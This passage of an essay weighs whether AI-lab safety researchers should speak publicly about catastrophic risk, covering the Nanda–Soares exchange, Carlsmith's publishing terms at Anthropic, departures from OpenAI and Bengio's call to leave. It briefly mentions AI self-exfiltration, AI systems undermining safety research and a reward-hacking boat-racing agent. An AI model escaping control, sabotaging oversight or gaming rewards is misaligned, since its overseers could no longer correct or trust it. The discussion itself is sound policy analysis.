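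Nanda agreed that the stronger statement would mean something different, but he doubted that a handful of researchers could change anything by making it. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, was already issuing such warnings, and the heads of the labs were not joining in. Nanda said he would be "pretty shocked" if more than 50 of the labs' thousands of employees were willing to speak out this way. He thought that even if half of all safety staff did, the other half would disagree in good faith, and officials would still hear conflicting expert opinions.

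Soares accepted that 50 might be hard to reach. He guessed that 12 respected people at one lab would be enough to widen the Overton window there, and that the heads of labs might eventually find it easier to say the same thing. He expected lab staff to be easier to move than policy experts, who can dismiss a lab's warning by saying its author obviously doesn't believe it.

By this stage Nanda was estimating whether officials would hear a clear message, and Soares whether colleagues would. Both could be right, because a dozen researchers might well change what people at one company say informally without any official finding out.

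### Dissent inside the company

Nanda sympathised with the aim of changing a lab's culture but thought public statements were the wrong method. He would rather see someone write an internal memo and get people talking about it, or post the most convincing examples of alarming AI behaviour where many colleagues would see them. He pointed out that most safety researchers have no public profile, so their colleagues don't know what they have or haven't said in public. A comment in a company-wide channel is far more visible to colleagues and much less likely to cause trouble with the press.

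Soares conceded most of this. He thought a researcher whom few outsiders have heard of would probably do better to try earnestly to change minds internally than to make a public statement. Nanda thought his own suggestion would be extremely hard to carry out and could damage the cause if someone did it badly. He didn't rank it among his top priorities, though he expected it to become easier as AI became more frightening.

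Outsiders never hear internal dissent. Even if a lab were full of employees who told each other that the race is reckless, a legislator would have only the company's official statements to go on. Soares therefore kept returning to the researchers who do appear in public.

### Permission to speak to the media

Nanda agreed that interviews were more of a problem than ordinary silence, though he noted that only a small fraction of safety staff give them. As he understood it, employees at large companies in general may talk to journalists or go on podcasts if the company trusts them not to cause a headline about something shocking a safety researcher said. He said they can get away with more by using jargon, such as "self exfiltration" instead of saying that the AI might escape the data centre.

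Nanda called this a repeated game, meaning that the same parties deal with each other again and again, so what someone does today affects how the others treat them tomorrow. A researcher who speaks bluntly in one interview may achieve something with it but lose permission to give any more. Even one blunt interview can be hard to give, because communications departments often demand the right to edit a podcast before it comes out, and the podcast's makers have reason to agree because they want to interview other people from the same company. Nanda concluded that the right move was to cooperate. He said only true things, took care over the more provocative ones, and avoided subjects where he had nothing worthwhile to say.

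The argument depends on the careful interviews doing some good. Giving up ten cautious appearances for one outburst would be a mistake if they teach listeners a lot about AI safety, but little would be lost if, as Soares suspected, they mainly leave listeners believing that the experts have things under control. He thought most people who listen to podcasts on AI alignment hear plenty of cheerful optimism and none of the horror that a chance of destruction above 5 percent ought to inspire.

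Nanda admitted that this could happen with his own interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast. He wrote that anyone who assumed he was speaking his mind fully "may make some incorrect inferences". He was sad about this and called it a real drawback, but one worth accepting. He thought audiences should always assume that anyone representing a large company is holding something back.

That advice is sensible but of little use to a listener. She may guess that Nanda is more worried than he sounds, but she can't tell how much more. In the interview he also declined to give his timelines or his p(doom), the probability he puts on catastrophe. He explained that forecasting these things is extremely hard, that people give too much weight to a prominent person's number, and that the field should prepare for a wide range of cases whatever the number is. He might well say the same if he worked at a university.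 But a listener who knows only that he was also being careful for his employer's sake can't tell how much each reason contributed.

Soares wanted researchers to mention in passing, in a friendly tone, that of course the whole situation is ridiculous and stopping would be better, and then get on with the technical discussion. This was less than Nanda seemed to fear, since Soares was not asking them to spend two hours attacking their industry. His model was the Roman senator Cato, who is supposed to have ended his speeches on any subject by saying that Carthage must be destroyed.

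Nanda thought a company was unlikely to fire someone over an aside. It would more probably advise the speaker not to do it again, or stop approving interviews. He thought an employee might be fired for repeatedly going on prominent podcasts, against instructions, to say inflammatory things that hurt the company. He considered that reasonable because the employee would in effect be running a campaign on the side.

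Soares replied that if a lab withdrew permission over a casual remark that many leading scientists agree with, the researcher should think hard about whether to work there at all. He said she could leave and give the restriction as her reason, and pointed to the attention that Daniel Kokotajlo's departure from OpenAI had attracted. Nanda doubted that a dispute over press policy would attract as much.

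Nanda also thought Soares was reading too much into media rules. The people who approve interviews are responsible for protecting the company's image. Other people, who may have quite different attitudes, decide which safety techniques go into a model and whether to delay a release. Soares agreed that companies are inconsistent in this way and suggested that a researcher who received a warning could use this by explaining to senior managers why extinction differs from an ordinary public relations problem, and seeing whether they backed the press office. She would then know what the company tolerates instead of guessing, although she would lose some goodwill by asking.

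### Troublemakers

Nanda was less worried about losing his job than about what executives would think of his colleagues. He said firing a safety researcher for speaking out would be foolish because it could create a martyr. But if public statements kept causing problems, senior figures might come to see safety researchers as "radical troublemakers" and stop listening to any of them. That would make it harder to influence particular decision-makers, the part of the inside game he had most hope for.

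A commenter asked how likely this was. Nanda answered that it had surely happened to some extent already. OpenAI had, by his count, lost safety staff in about three waves, and people had seen its board's firing of Sam Altman in November 2023 as an attempted coup. He assumed that leaders at other labs had taken note. He stressed that he did not mean serious retaliation. Executives at almost any company that cares about its image would prefer to choose its message themselves, even if that message was a loud warning.

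OpenAI's history gives his worry some support. Three board members focused on AGI safety lost their seats after Altman returned, and Kokotajlo later told Fortune (2024) that people who concentrated on the subject were "being increasingly marginalized". But these people had tried to remove the chief executive, or were associated with people who had, a far greater provocation than a remark on a podcast. The same events could also be a warning against relying on influence from within, since safety-minded people held seats on the company's own board and still lost. The commenter who had asked Nanda for his estimate thought that if executives reacted this way to candour, it was evidence against having much influence at his lab.

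### Lending approval by being there

Soares's most serious charge was that a safety researcher's silence lends support to the race. He argued that companies defend the race partly by pointing out that they employ people to make AI safe, and that if those people never call the race a mistake, outsiders will assume they approve of it. He called this "alignmentwashing", a form of safetywashing, which means using safety work or safety staff to make dangerous development look acceptable. He thought that if every alignment researcher resigned at once over the insanity of the race, policymakers would take far more notice than they do of warnings.

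Nanda doubted that even a mass walkout would take away the companies' excuse. Much ordinary product work involves getting a model to do what its makers intend, for example by stopping it from flattering users or cheating on training tasks. Most people who do such work aren't thinking about extinction and would not resign, and a company could present them to policymakers as its alignment team. He accepted that a walkout would have some effect as whistleblowing, but wasn't sure how much in the political climate of 2025.

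His reply is convincing about a walkout, which nobody expected, but less so about well-known individuals, because an official who has heard of a particular researcher won't be as reassured by a team of product engineers. The approval such a person lends also depends on what she says. If she works on safety at a lab and regularly tells audiences that all the labs should stop, the company will find it hard to cite her as proof that everything is under control.

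Zvi Mowshowitz, who doesn't work at a lab, said in 80,000 Hours' *Zvi Mowshowitz on sleeping on sleeper agents* that people could reasonably take a lab job they believed to be helpful, if they were ready to quit when asked to do something harmful. He said they should not take work they knew to be "actively unhelpful" because they thought someone else would do worse or because they hoped to build influence. Nanda would meet this standard, since he thinks his research does good directly. He also told Soares that people who are very worried about extinction should join a lab only if they expect to reduce the risk on balance.

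### What other staff said

Leo Gao, an OpenAI employee who posts as leogao, wrote that racing to build superintelligence before anyone knows how to stop it killing everyone "seems really bad", and that he wished "we could coordinate to not do that". He had said so loudly many times before. Readers were delighted, and Nanda also agreed with the statement, which puzzled people who had just read his refusal.

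Nanda explained that Gao's statement called for much less than the post did, although he knew that Gao's actual views were stronger. Someone could agree with the statement and still oppose any government ban, expect researchers to solve the problem in time, or think that in practice the labs should keep racing. Another commenter insisted that in context Gao obviously meant that nobody knows how to build superintelligence safely, so the labs should not be racing now. One of the post's authors called Gao's statement good, but wanted researchers to say outright that they would support a coordinated halt and that the current situation isn't promising enough to do without one. If careful readers on a specialist forum couldn't agree on how much Gao had said, a legislator would be unlikely to work it out.

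An Anthropic employee who works on making models more capable went further than Gao. The employee thought that lab staff tended to be "cagier and less blunt" than was ideal, and called the world's approach to AI "incredibly reckless" to help make bluntness normal. They thought a global moratorium of a few decades would be a substantial improvement, though slowing progress to between a fifth and a tenth of its speed would probably be better still. They were about 70 percent confident that a moratorium would help, but much more pessimistic about one that left out hardware and algorithms. They often said such things at work and hadn't found that it hurt them socially, but didn't assume the same was true at other labs.

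Other staff had little to hold back. An OpenAI employee wrote that dangerous superintelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity, but that the odds of it killing or disempowering people in the next few decades were tiny because the employee expected others to work very hard to prevent it. The employee felt good about advancing OpenAI's technology and opposed a general pause, but would happily support banning dangerous superintelligence in advance. Another commenter, who opposed a ban or pause, supported Gao for speaking his mind and thought it important that employees at OpenAI and other labs feel free to do the same.

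One commenter who supported Nanda had signed several open letters, including the 2023 call for a pause, but now thought that call premature. The commenter argued that political will for a pause might run out, so it would be better to wait for stronger evidence and for AI systems that could help with safety research. One of the post's authors replied that experts can say a coordinated halt would be much better than the race and leave politicians to judge when to attempt it. The 2023 statement on extinction had similarly given no date and made no specific demand, and people could still cite it two years later.

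A researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind had once agreed with Nanda but now sided with Soares. While at OpenAI, the researcher had felt "a vague miasma of fear" about speaking publicly, but in retrospect could often find no concrete consequence worth fearing. Even during a period of being roughly indifferent about leaving the company, the researcher had been afraid of making people angry enough to fire them. The researcher had come to think that reputational risks to a company depend on herd behavior, in which almost everyone watches what others are watching and few act on their own beliefs. On this view, a few honest people can change a lot, while quiet influence may strengthen the taboo. To break the habit, the researcher suggested looking for things to say that the company would seem plainly unjust for firing someone over.

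As evidence, the researcher claimed that ChatGPT had made quiet influence in Washington irrelevant by changing what people there could discuss. Another commenter objected that ChatGPT had changed minds by showing the public what AI could do, which is weak evidence about the effect of brave individuals. The objection is good, but the account of the fear itself is more valuable. Someone who doesn't know what they are afraid of isn't weighing the pros and cons of speaking, and may later describe their silence as a strategy.

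### An expected-value example

Neither Nanda nor Soares quantified the whole choice. The figures below are invented and show only how the parts of their arguments fit together.

Suppose that a safety researcher's work inside a lab lowers the chance of catastrophe by 10 in a million. If she calls in public for all the labs to stop, executives will trust her less and she will lose a fifth of that effect, or 2 in a million. Her statement lowers the chance of catastrophe by 1 in a million through its influence on officials and the public. Speaking leaves her total contribution at 8 + 1 = 9, against 10 if she keeps quiet, so she should keep quiet. In general, speaking is worthwhile when

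*v* > *s* × *I*

where *v* is the public effect of her voice, *I* is her influence inside the lab, and *s* is the share of that influence she would lose.

The answer changes easily. If her internal influence, *I*, is worth less than 5 in a million, she should speak, because a fifth of it is then less than 1 in a million. She estimates *I* herself, and her salary and pride give her reasons to estimate it high. She should also speak if she would lose less than a tenth of her influence by doing so. The passing remark that Soares recommended might have half the public effect of a full statement, in which case it is worth making if she would lose less than a twentieth of her influence.

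Soares's charge about approval also changes the comparison. Suppose her silent presence reassures officials and so raises the chance of catastrophe by 3 in a million, and that speaking out would cancel this effect. Silence is then worth 10 − 3 = 7, while speaking is still worth 9. With these figures, any approval effect above 1 in a million would reverse the decision.

Nanda's fear about troublemakers weighs against speaking publicly. If a researcher's public statement also reduces the influence of 49 equally influential colleagues by 1 percent each, the lab's safety staff together lose another 4.9 in a million, more than twice the researcher's own loss. A researcher who considers only the risk to her own career would overlook this additional loss.

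Now suppose all 50 face the same choice and reason the same way. Together, their internal work lowers the chance of catastrophe by 500 in a million. The table shows what happens, in chances per million, if they speak together. It leaves out the approval effect.

| What happens | Public benefit | Influence lost | Net effect |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One researcher speaks alone and loses 20% | 1 | 2 | −1 |
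| All 50 speak, and the individual effects simply add up | 50 | 100 | −50 |
| All 50 speak, are more convincing together, and lose 5% each | 150 | 25 | +125 |
| All 50 speak and lose 5% each, but officials had heard it all before | 20 | 25 | −5 |
| All 50 speak and are more convincing together, but executives turn on them and they lose 40% each | 150 | 200 | −50 |

If speaking is a mistake for one person and the effects simply add up, it is also a mistake for 50. Speaking together is worthwhile only if their voices reinforce one another or the company can't easily sideline so many people at once. Even then, it fails if executives become more opposed to the whole group. Soares expected voices to reinforce one another once about a dozen people spoke. Nanda's remarks about Hinton and about troublemakers correspond to the last two rows.

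The third row is the stag hunt that Bagiński and Buteau had in mind. Each researcher would lose by speaking alone, so all 50 stay silent, although they could have achieved a great deal by speaking together. Reasoning alike doesn't solve this unless each can count on the others. They could sign a joint letter to be published only once enough people have signed, or a few whose influence is safe could speak first. The Anthropic employee who favoured a moratorium had thought about a similar problem. The employee would probably have quit if large numbers of people at other labs had felt the same way, but saw no sign that others were deciding on that basis and so stayed.

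### What happened to people who spoke

Events in 2026 provide some evidence about how much influence people lose by speaking publicly. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Gao was still on OpenAI's technical staff in July, when he compared AI's coming takeover of AI research to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down". Soares had mentioned Evan Hubinger of Anthropic as someone who could apparently speak bluntly and keep his job. A year later Hubinger was leading alignment science there, and Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes him putting the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 percent. Speaking candidly hadn't ended either man's career. Only their colleagues could say whether it had reduced their influence on particular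 decisions, and a junior researcher might not get the same latitude.

Nanda's estimate of 50 is harder to check. Far more lab employees than that signed the July 2026 letter on slowing automated AI development, but Fortune (2026) reported that the signatories were not asking any company to slow down at the time. Amodei signed it, and so did Anca Dragan, one of the DeepMind safety leaders Nanda had told 80,000 Hours he respected. Employees risked very little by signing a letter their bosses had also signed. Nobody has yet asked the same people to sign a request to shut down every lab, including their own.

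## Joe Carlsmith's terms at Anthropic, and leaving in order to speak

One recruit to a frontier lab, Joe Carlsmith, had already written something close to such a request. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he said that a wiser and better coordinated world would not let any company, including Anthropic, develop superintelligence with current knowledge. Carlsmith, a philosopher, had spent nearly seven years at Open Philanthropy, where he came to lead a team that studied what was at stake in advanced AI. He was about to join Anthropic to help write the constitution that sets out how the company wants its AI model, Claude, to behave.

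Carlsmith tried to keep both the job and his freedom to speak by agreeing on terms in advance. Daniel Kokotajlo and Miles Brundage, who left OpenAI in 2024, decided they could do more from outside.

### What he said about his new employer

Carlsmith put the probability that the technology would destroy "the entire future of the human species" in double digits. He thought Anthropic had a serious chance of causing human extinction or disempowerment, or of playing an important part in it, and that everyone who chose to work there should face this. He wrote that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on every living person. Ideally, he thought, no single government or international project would be in that position either, but he was less sure that this was feasible.

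Carlsmith didn't think anyone had an adequate plan for building superintelligence. The most promising plan he knew of, which he had spent much of the past year writing up, was either to "get lucky, or to get the AIs to solve the problem for us". Developers would be lucky if controlling superintelligence didn't require rapid scientific advances. If it did, they would need AI systems to make those advances, but people would struggle to check the work and the systems might be trying to undermine it. The only viable justification he saw for building superintelligence was that someone else would build it anyway, and he thought an enforced agreement binding everyone would remove that justification.

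Carlsmith also said he was much more worried than Anthropic's leaders and staff typically were about misalignment, meaning that an AI pursues goals its makers did not intend. He thought he would plausibly push harder for regulation than the company did, and be more explicit about the danger of losing control of AI.

But Carlsmith added that the considerations about being explicit get complicated. He reasoned in a footnote that Anthropic's technical views on misalignment may be unusually credible because it leads the industry, so it should "spend its 'crying danger' points wisely". This is the credibility argument again, applied to a company. It makes sense for an alarm about a particular model, since a false alarm would make people less likely to believe the next one. It is less convincing as a reason to play down a standing estimate, because a company that always says the risk is above 10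 percent isn't raising a new alarm each time it repeats the number.

Carlsmith was also willing to criticise Anthropic's record. Some early investors seem to have got the impression that the company had committed not to push the frontier of AI capabilities. He wrote that if Anthropic had made and broken such a commitment, people should trust its safety commitments less, though he also credited it with holding back in the past at some cost. He thought companies' ability to revise their responsible scaling policies showed the limits of voluntary rules, and less than four months later Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause.

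All this appeared about two weeks before he started the job, so what he has written since is a better test of his freedom to speak. In March 2026 he published *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, in which he argued that humanity should at least build the means to slow AI down. He wrote that anyone who admits that survival might require restraint but still opposes it is in effect saying that in such a case "our plan is to die". He also warned that an international slowdown could concentrate power or cede ground to authoritarian governments. The essay is much blunter than most lab staff are in public. But it is about what the world should do, which a company can tolerate more easily than an attack on one of its own decisions.

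### The terms

A job at a lab might restrict or distort what he told the public, and Carlsmith called this a key concern in deciding whether to move. He and Anthropic settled on three rules:

- He gets the company's approval for public writing that is specifically about his work there, such as his work on Claude's constitution.
- He can write freely about everything else, including AI, if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself and without the approval of Anthropic's communications staff.
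- He keeps the communications staff informally updated about the AI-related writing he is planning.

Carlsmith would see it as a strong reason to leave Anthropic if he could not do roughly the amount and type of public writing he wanted.

These terms avoid much of the difficulty Nanda described with permission for interviews. To silence Carlsmith on AI risk, Anthropic would have to go back on an agreement he has made public. Because the terms are public, his readers also know that when he leaves something out of an essay on AI risk, the communications staff had no right to remove it.

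The approval rule, though, covers the subject he has the most inside knowledge about. *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions* (2026) records a talk he gave at Yale Law School on a subject that seems to fall under that rule. It opens with the same statement as his essay, that he speaks for himself and not for his employer. The audience can't tell from that statement whether the company had to approve the rest of the talk.

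The third rule lets the communications staff react before he publishes but gives them no veto. An author who expects a colleague to dislike a paragraph may soften it without being asked.

### What the terms leave unsolved

Carlsmith himself expected some informal and social pressure, and thought that people would scrutinise a lab employee's opinions in ways that might discourage him from giving them. Written terms can't prevent this. Fortune (2024) reports that Sam Altman berated Helen Toner, then a member of OpenAI's board, for co-writing a paper on AI safety that implicitly criticised the company. Toner's board could dismiss Altman, so an ordinary employee has much more to fear from an angry chief executive than she did, even with the right to publish.

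Confidential information is harder to deal with. Carlsmith did not expect it to affect his writing on AI risk in general very much. But if an unpublished test convinced him that the danger was twice what he had thought, he could publish the new estimate but not his reason for it, and readers would have to take it on trust. He might then prefer not to publish the estimate.

He also mentioned that he would be busy. If he writes less about risk in his second year than in his first, outsiders will not be able to tell whether he is short of time or has become more careful.

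His views might change too, because a company is a closed environment and people absorb what those around them think. Carlsmith planned to stay in touch with people who saw AI differently, but he would not rule out learning things that brought his views closer to his colleagues'. Few lab staff have left a dated record of their views, but his 2025 post gives readers one to compare with whatever he says later.

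An employee who holds shares in her company loses money if a warning scares off its customers. Carlsmith intended to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave Anthropic or see its shares fall. He noted that he already owned public AI-related stocks, so this conflict of interest was not entirely new. But he acknowledged that someone inside a company can affect the trade-off between safety and its share value much more directly. Zvi (2026), in *AI #195*, gave 19 November 2026 as the date of Anthropic's initial public offering. A listing lets staff see each day how much bad news costs them, but it also makes it easier for them to sell their shares and remove the conflict.

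Carlsmith said he would not feel bound to defend Anthropic or to "speak out every time Anthropic does or says something I disagree with". Under these terms, if Anthropic weakens a safety rule and he says nothing, readers can't tell whether he approves or objects. Nobody could comment on everything a large company does, but he could have promised to speak whenever he thinks the company has made a catastrophe noticeably more likely.

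Carlsmith wrote the post partly to keep people from reading too much approval into his choice of employer, which answers part of Nate Soares's charge that safety staff lend support to the race by working at the labs. One commenter said that the post "reads as a full justification for not working at Anthropic", and thought Carlsmith knew deep down that the job was unconscionable and was straining to justify it. Another replied that Carlsmith judged the objections to be weaker than his critic did. Readers can't tell from the post which commenter is right, but they can argue the question because Carlsmith set out the case against himself in detail.

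### Staff without a public name

Carlsmith had good bargaining power because he had a readership, a body of published work and a secure job. If Anthropic had refused his terms, he could have stayed where he was and told people why. A 25-year-old engineer with a first offer from a lab has none of these advantages, and few people will notice if the company later breaks its promises.

On the other hand, a lab gives up little by agreeing to let an unknown engineer write what she likes, because few journalists will quote her. The greater obstacle may be that raising the subject in a job negotiation suggests she plans to say something awkward. A company could solve this by giving every employee the same written terms, whereas Carlsmith described an arrangement he had reached for himself. An unknown recruit can still copy the easiest part of what he did by publishing her views before she starts.

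Staff can also speak as a group. In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter in which they asked for a "right to warn" the public about AI without reprisal. TIME describes this as a call for whistleblower-like protections. The four current OpenAI employees who signed did so anonymously, while Nanda signed by name. Far more people signed the July 2026 letter that Nolan reported. Signing with so many others is fairly safe for someone nobody has heard of, but a letter can only contain what all its signatories will accept, so none of them could have used it to give a personal estimate of the risk or list disagreements with their employer, as Carlsmith did.

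### Two departures from OpenAI

Kokotajlo joined OpenAI as a governance researcher in 2022 and resigned in April 2024. He explained that he was "losing confidence that it would behave responsibly around the time of AGI", as Gizmodo's *Daniel Kokotajlo* reports. According to TIME, he refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, although refusing put about $2 million of his equity at risk.

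While he worked at OpenAI, he could say publicly that powerful AI was near. In November 2023, he said in a published discussion of timelines that he expected AI to be able to do almost all remote work within about four years. Leaving freed him to talk about OpenAI itself. He helped write the "right to warn" letter, which argued that AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid oversight. In August 2024, he told Goldman (2024), for *Exodus at OpenAI*, that nearly half of the staff who had once worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left. A current employee would have been very unlikely to give a reporter that figure under their own name.

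Kokotajlo lost his view of the company's unreleased work and whatever say he had in its decisions, which was probably little for a researcher who no longer trusted the leadership. He gained a much larger audience, which by the following spring included the vice president of the United States. Risking so much money also made him more believable, because people who dismiss warnings about AI as advertising have trouble explaining why anyone would risk money to give them.

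Most people who leave can't expect the same. William Saunders, who had worked on OpenAI's team for controlling superhuman AI, resigned two months before Kokotajlo and answered "no comment" when people asked why. He signed the letter that June and testified to a Senate subcommittee in September, but far fewer people know his name.

Brundage had more influence to give up, since he had spent over six years at OpenAI and advised its executives and board on whether the company and the world were ready for AGI. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, Brundage (2024) explained that people now examined OpenAI's publications from so many angles that it was hard for him to publish on everything he thought important. He considered some restrictions reasonable and had helped write several versions of the company's rules, but he wrote that "for me the constraints have become too much". He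 also wanted to be less biased, and he had already told executives and the board much of what he thought OpenAI needed to do.

In the same post, Brundage wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI, and that the world wasn't ready either. He did not think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial. If he was right, they accepted a view that many outsiders would have found alarming.

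Brundage was especially looking forward to telling policymakers that they needed to act faster, because people often dismiss this as hype when it comes from industry. Proponents of the inside game usually assume that a position at a lab makes a person more credible, but Brundage thought he would be more credible on this subject from outside.

When Brundage left, OpenAI split up his team and moved its members elsewhere in the company. One of them, Rosie Campbell, left within weeks and told colleagues that she could no longer see a place for herself doing the team's kind of work. Beebom's *OpenAI Exodus Continues* reports that Brundage had urged those who stayed to speak their minds and raise concerns internally. But they now had to do so without a senior adviser on their side.

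Leaving OpenAI did not immediately make Brundage fully independent. He thanked Altman and OpenAI's head of communications for their comments on drafts of his farewell post. The company offered him funding and early access to its models, and would have no right to review what he published. He had not decided whether to accept, because even unconditional support might make him look less independent. But in March 2025 he accused OpenAI of rewriting the history of how cautiously it had released GPT-2, an early model, and in January 2026 he launched AVERI, a non-profit that promotes independent audits of frontier labs.

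In 2024, Brundage expected to lose access to some information about the most advanced systems, but he thought the public could use nearly everything the labs had. Joe Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, described the frontier as "invisible to everyone outside the companies", and feared that a lab could lose control of its systems without the public ever knowing. If the frontier is that hidden, the knowledge of anyone who leaves now will go out of date much faster than Brundage's did. Benton was moving to the testing group METR, where he may still see some of what he would otherwise have lost access to.

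These cases suggest that the choice of whether to stay at a lab or leave depends largely on what a person wants to say. Carlsmith mainly wanted to argue that superintelligence is too dangerous to build yet, and he can do that from inside Anthropic. Kokotajlo wanted to say that his own employer was behaving irresponsibly. No lab is likely to agree to terms that let a researcher say that month after month, and colleagues would soon stop confiding in a researcher who did.

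### Bengio's call to leave

On 8 October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published an open letter to the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work. Bengio (2026), who has never worked for any of the frontier companies he was criticising, told them that if they truly prioritised safety, it was time to leave those companies.

Bengio's argument is mainly about whose work staff are helping, and only partly about speech. He wrote that safety efforts at the companies were not slowing the race enough, because they sometimes conflict with the goal of making the next model easier to ship. He rejected the argument that the United States must build advanced AI before China, or one American company before another, since nobody was prepared to build it safely. He also doubted that governments would regulate in time. He said he had once avoided thinking that his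 own research could do harm, so that he could keep doing work he loved. He also quoted Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic, on the fatalism that kept colleagues in their jobs.

Carlsmith had accepted much of this a year earlier. He thought that no company had an adequate plan and that racing might lead Anthropic into catastrophically dangerous choices. But he believed that labs could do some valuable things better than anyone else, such as studying alarming behaviour in the newest models, sharing credible evidence of danger, supporting the right regulations, and perhaps at some point "freaking out at the right time and in the right way". On balance he thought the world was better off with Anthropic than without it, though he was less sure than he would have liked. Even if he was wrong about that, he thought a person could still do good there, depending on the job.

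They differ most on whether a lab will do these valuable things when they become expensive. Carlsmith himself was wary of any plan that relied on Anthropic acting at a crippling cost to its business. This seriously weakens the case for staying, because a company's most valuable warning, that its best model is too dangerous to use, would also be its most expensive. He also wrote that Anthropic might one day have to drop out of the race. A commenter asked what conditions would justify that, but Carlsmith's post doesn't give any.

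Bengio's advice has a similar weakness. He conceded that people inside have far more information and resources than the public. If the most worried staff all followed his advice, the public would hear a great deal from them at first, but the labs would then have fewer employees likely to notice or report a danger, and less worried people would be deciding when a model was safe enough. Worried employees who stay could still warn the public about later dangers, though this helps only if they do speak.

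Bengio also had a stake in the decision, much as a salary and shares give Carlsmith one. He had founded LawZero, a non-profit that aims to build AI that is safe by design. He wrote that Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it, but that it lacked time and "people like you". LawZero also means that a researcher who leaves a lab need not give up technical work. In a footnote to his 2025 post, Carlsmith had guessed that if he ever left Anthropic, it would most likely be because he could do better work somewhere else.

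## The 2026 dispute over whether Anthropic understates the danger

Before he joined Anthropic, Carlsmith wrote that he was much more worried about misaligned AI than Anthropic's leaders typically were. In April 2026, several people outside the AI labs argued over whether those leaders really are less worried or only sound that way. Bensinger of MIRI accused Dario Amodei and people around the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) of playing down the danger to look credible. Scott Alexander and Buck Shlegeris disagreed with him for different reasons.

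### What Anthropic's leaders say about sounding alarmist

Amodei has explained his choice of tone more than once. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay about how much good AI could do, he gave four reasons why he and Anthropic had said little about the benefits until then. First, he thought market forces would deliver many of the benefits anyway, whereas people could still change how the risks turned out. Second, he thought a company that praises its own technology can sound like a propagandist. Third, he disliked hearing AI executives and well-known commentators on AI risk talk like prophets leading their people to salvation. Fourth, he thought a "sci-fi" tone made people take claims less seriously.

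Amodei was explaining his silence about AI's benefits, not admitting to reticence about its risks. He wrote that most people underestimated both. But his dislike of prophecy and science fiction also limits how he can warn people, because it is hard to describe human extinction without sounding a little like either. One reader contrasted his published writing with OpenAI's page on its team for controlling superhuman AI, which mentioned extinction in its second paragraph. The reader had not heard Amodei's podcast interviews and acknowledged that he might be blunter in them.

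His co-founder Jack Clark was more open about his feelings in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025), a speech he gave at a Berkeley conference in October 2025. He compared humanity to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom, except that when we turn on the light we find real creatures and not a pile of clothes. He said he was "deeply afraid", partly because he could see AI systems starting to design their successors. He also recalled an AI trained on a boat-racing game, which he and Amodei had written about at OpenAI in 2016. Its boat kept crashing and catching fire because circling back to the same target scored more points than finishing the race. Clark thought that language models trained to be helpful posed the same problem.

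Clark said it was "time to be clear about what I think", which suggests that he had been less clear before. He urged his audience of AI insiders to share their worries with far more people. But he wanted them to spend less time persuading the public of particular dangers, such as self-improving AI, and more time listening. He gave no probability of disaster, and by the end of the speech he was only "a little frightened".

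This speech led David Sacks to accuse Anthropic of fear-mongering, the sort of reaction that people who hold back want to avoid. Others suspect that the warnings are advertising. In *What Is Anthropic Thinking?*, an interview with Clark, Thompson (2026) quoted the writer Noah Smith, who had asked why the industry insists on telling customers that its product will make them useless and possibly kill them. Thompson pointed out that Henry Ford could truthfully have predicted hundreds of thousands of road deaths per decade, but carmakers of his time did not talk like that.

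Clark answered that technology companies had lost the public's trust by making overly rosy predictions, and that it would be "negligent" not to mention the risks. Thompson had just spoken of a chance that the industry would end the human race, but Clark described the risks as "ways we as a species could get this technology wrong". His phrase is much milder, and it spreads the responsibility from a few companies to everyone.

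Anthropic does not seem to have lost many customers because of its warnings. Thompson noted that its annual recurring revenue grew from $9 billion in December 2025 to more than $20 billion in March 2026. The warnings may not have contributed to this growth, so it doesn't show that they work as advertising. But it suggests that fear of losing business is a weak reason for Anthropic's staff to keep quiet. A better reason is the fear that listeners will dismiss a warning as a sales pitch.

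### The backlash argument

In January 2026 Amodei published his fullest case against alarmism, *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay he hoped would "jolt people awake". Axios reported that he wanted to provoke a public debate. The essay covers AI systems that turn on humanity, terrorists with biological weapons, AI-enabled dictatorship and mass unemployment. Before discussing these risks, Amodei asked readers to "avoid doomerism", by which he meant both believing that doom is inevitable and thinking about AI risk in a quasi-religious way.

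According to Amodei, some of the least sensible people warning about AI risk got the most attention in 2023 and 2024. They used off-putting language and demanded extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. He thought this made a backlash inevitable, and that by 2025 AI's opportunities, rather than its risks, were driving many political decisions. If he is right, the field lost much of its political support because of careless warnings, just before it needed that support most.

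Amodei offered no evidence that the language caused the change. Later in the same essay he gave another explanation, that even simple restrictions struggle to pass because AI is worth trillions of dollars a year. That money would have been at stake even if people had warned about AI in milder language.

He also thought the issue had become culturally polarised, but this is hard to see among voters. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June poll of 1,007 likely American voters, in which 88 percent of Democrats and 83 percent of Republicans wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. People tend to agree with whatever a pollster reads out, but this should affect both parties about equally. Amodei himself noted that the public seemed much more concerned than policymakers.

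Bensinger objected that the essay caricatured MIRI's position without naming MIRI, which made the caricature hard for readers to check. Amodei had also called the belief in inevitable doom self-fulfilling, yet he wrote that he could not see how anyone could convince authoritarian countries to stop building AI. Bensinger thought this pessimism about persuading them was a much clearer case of a belief that could be self-fulfilling, since governments that expect talks to fail are unlikely to attempt them.

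### Average statements

In the post that started the April dispute, Bensinger attributed three habits to Amodei and "a cluster of Open-Phil-ish people":

- They discuss only risks that they can already see in today's systems.
- They assume that researchers can make AI safe unless someone proves otherwise, but that governments can't cooperate unless someone proves they can.
- They coordinate to play down their fears, so that they will have allies and influence when an important opportunity comes.

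Bensinger later said he had worded these to expose their flaws and did not expect the people he was describing to endorse them. He also apologised for conflating Amodei's current views with the older habits of a much larger group.

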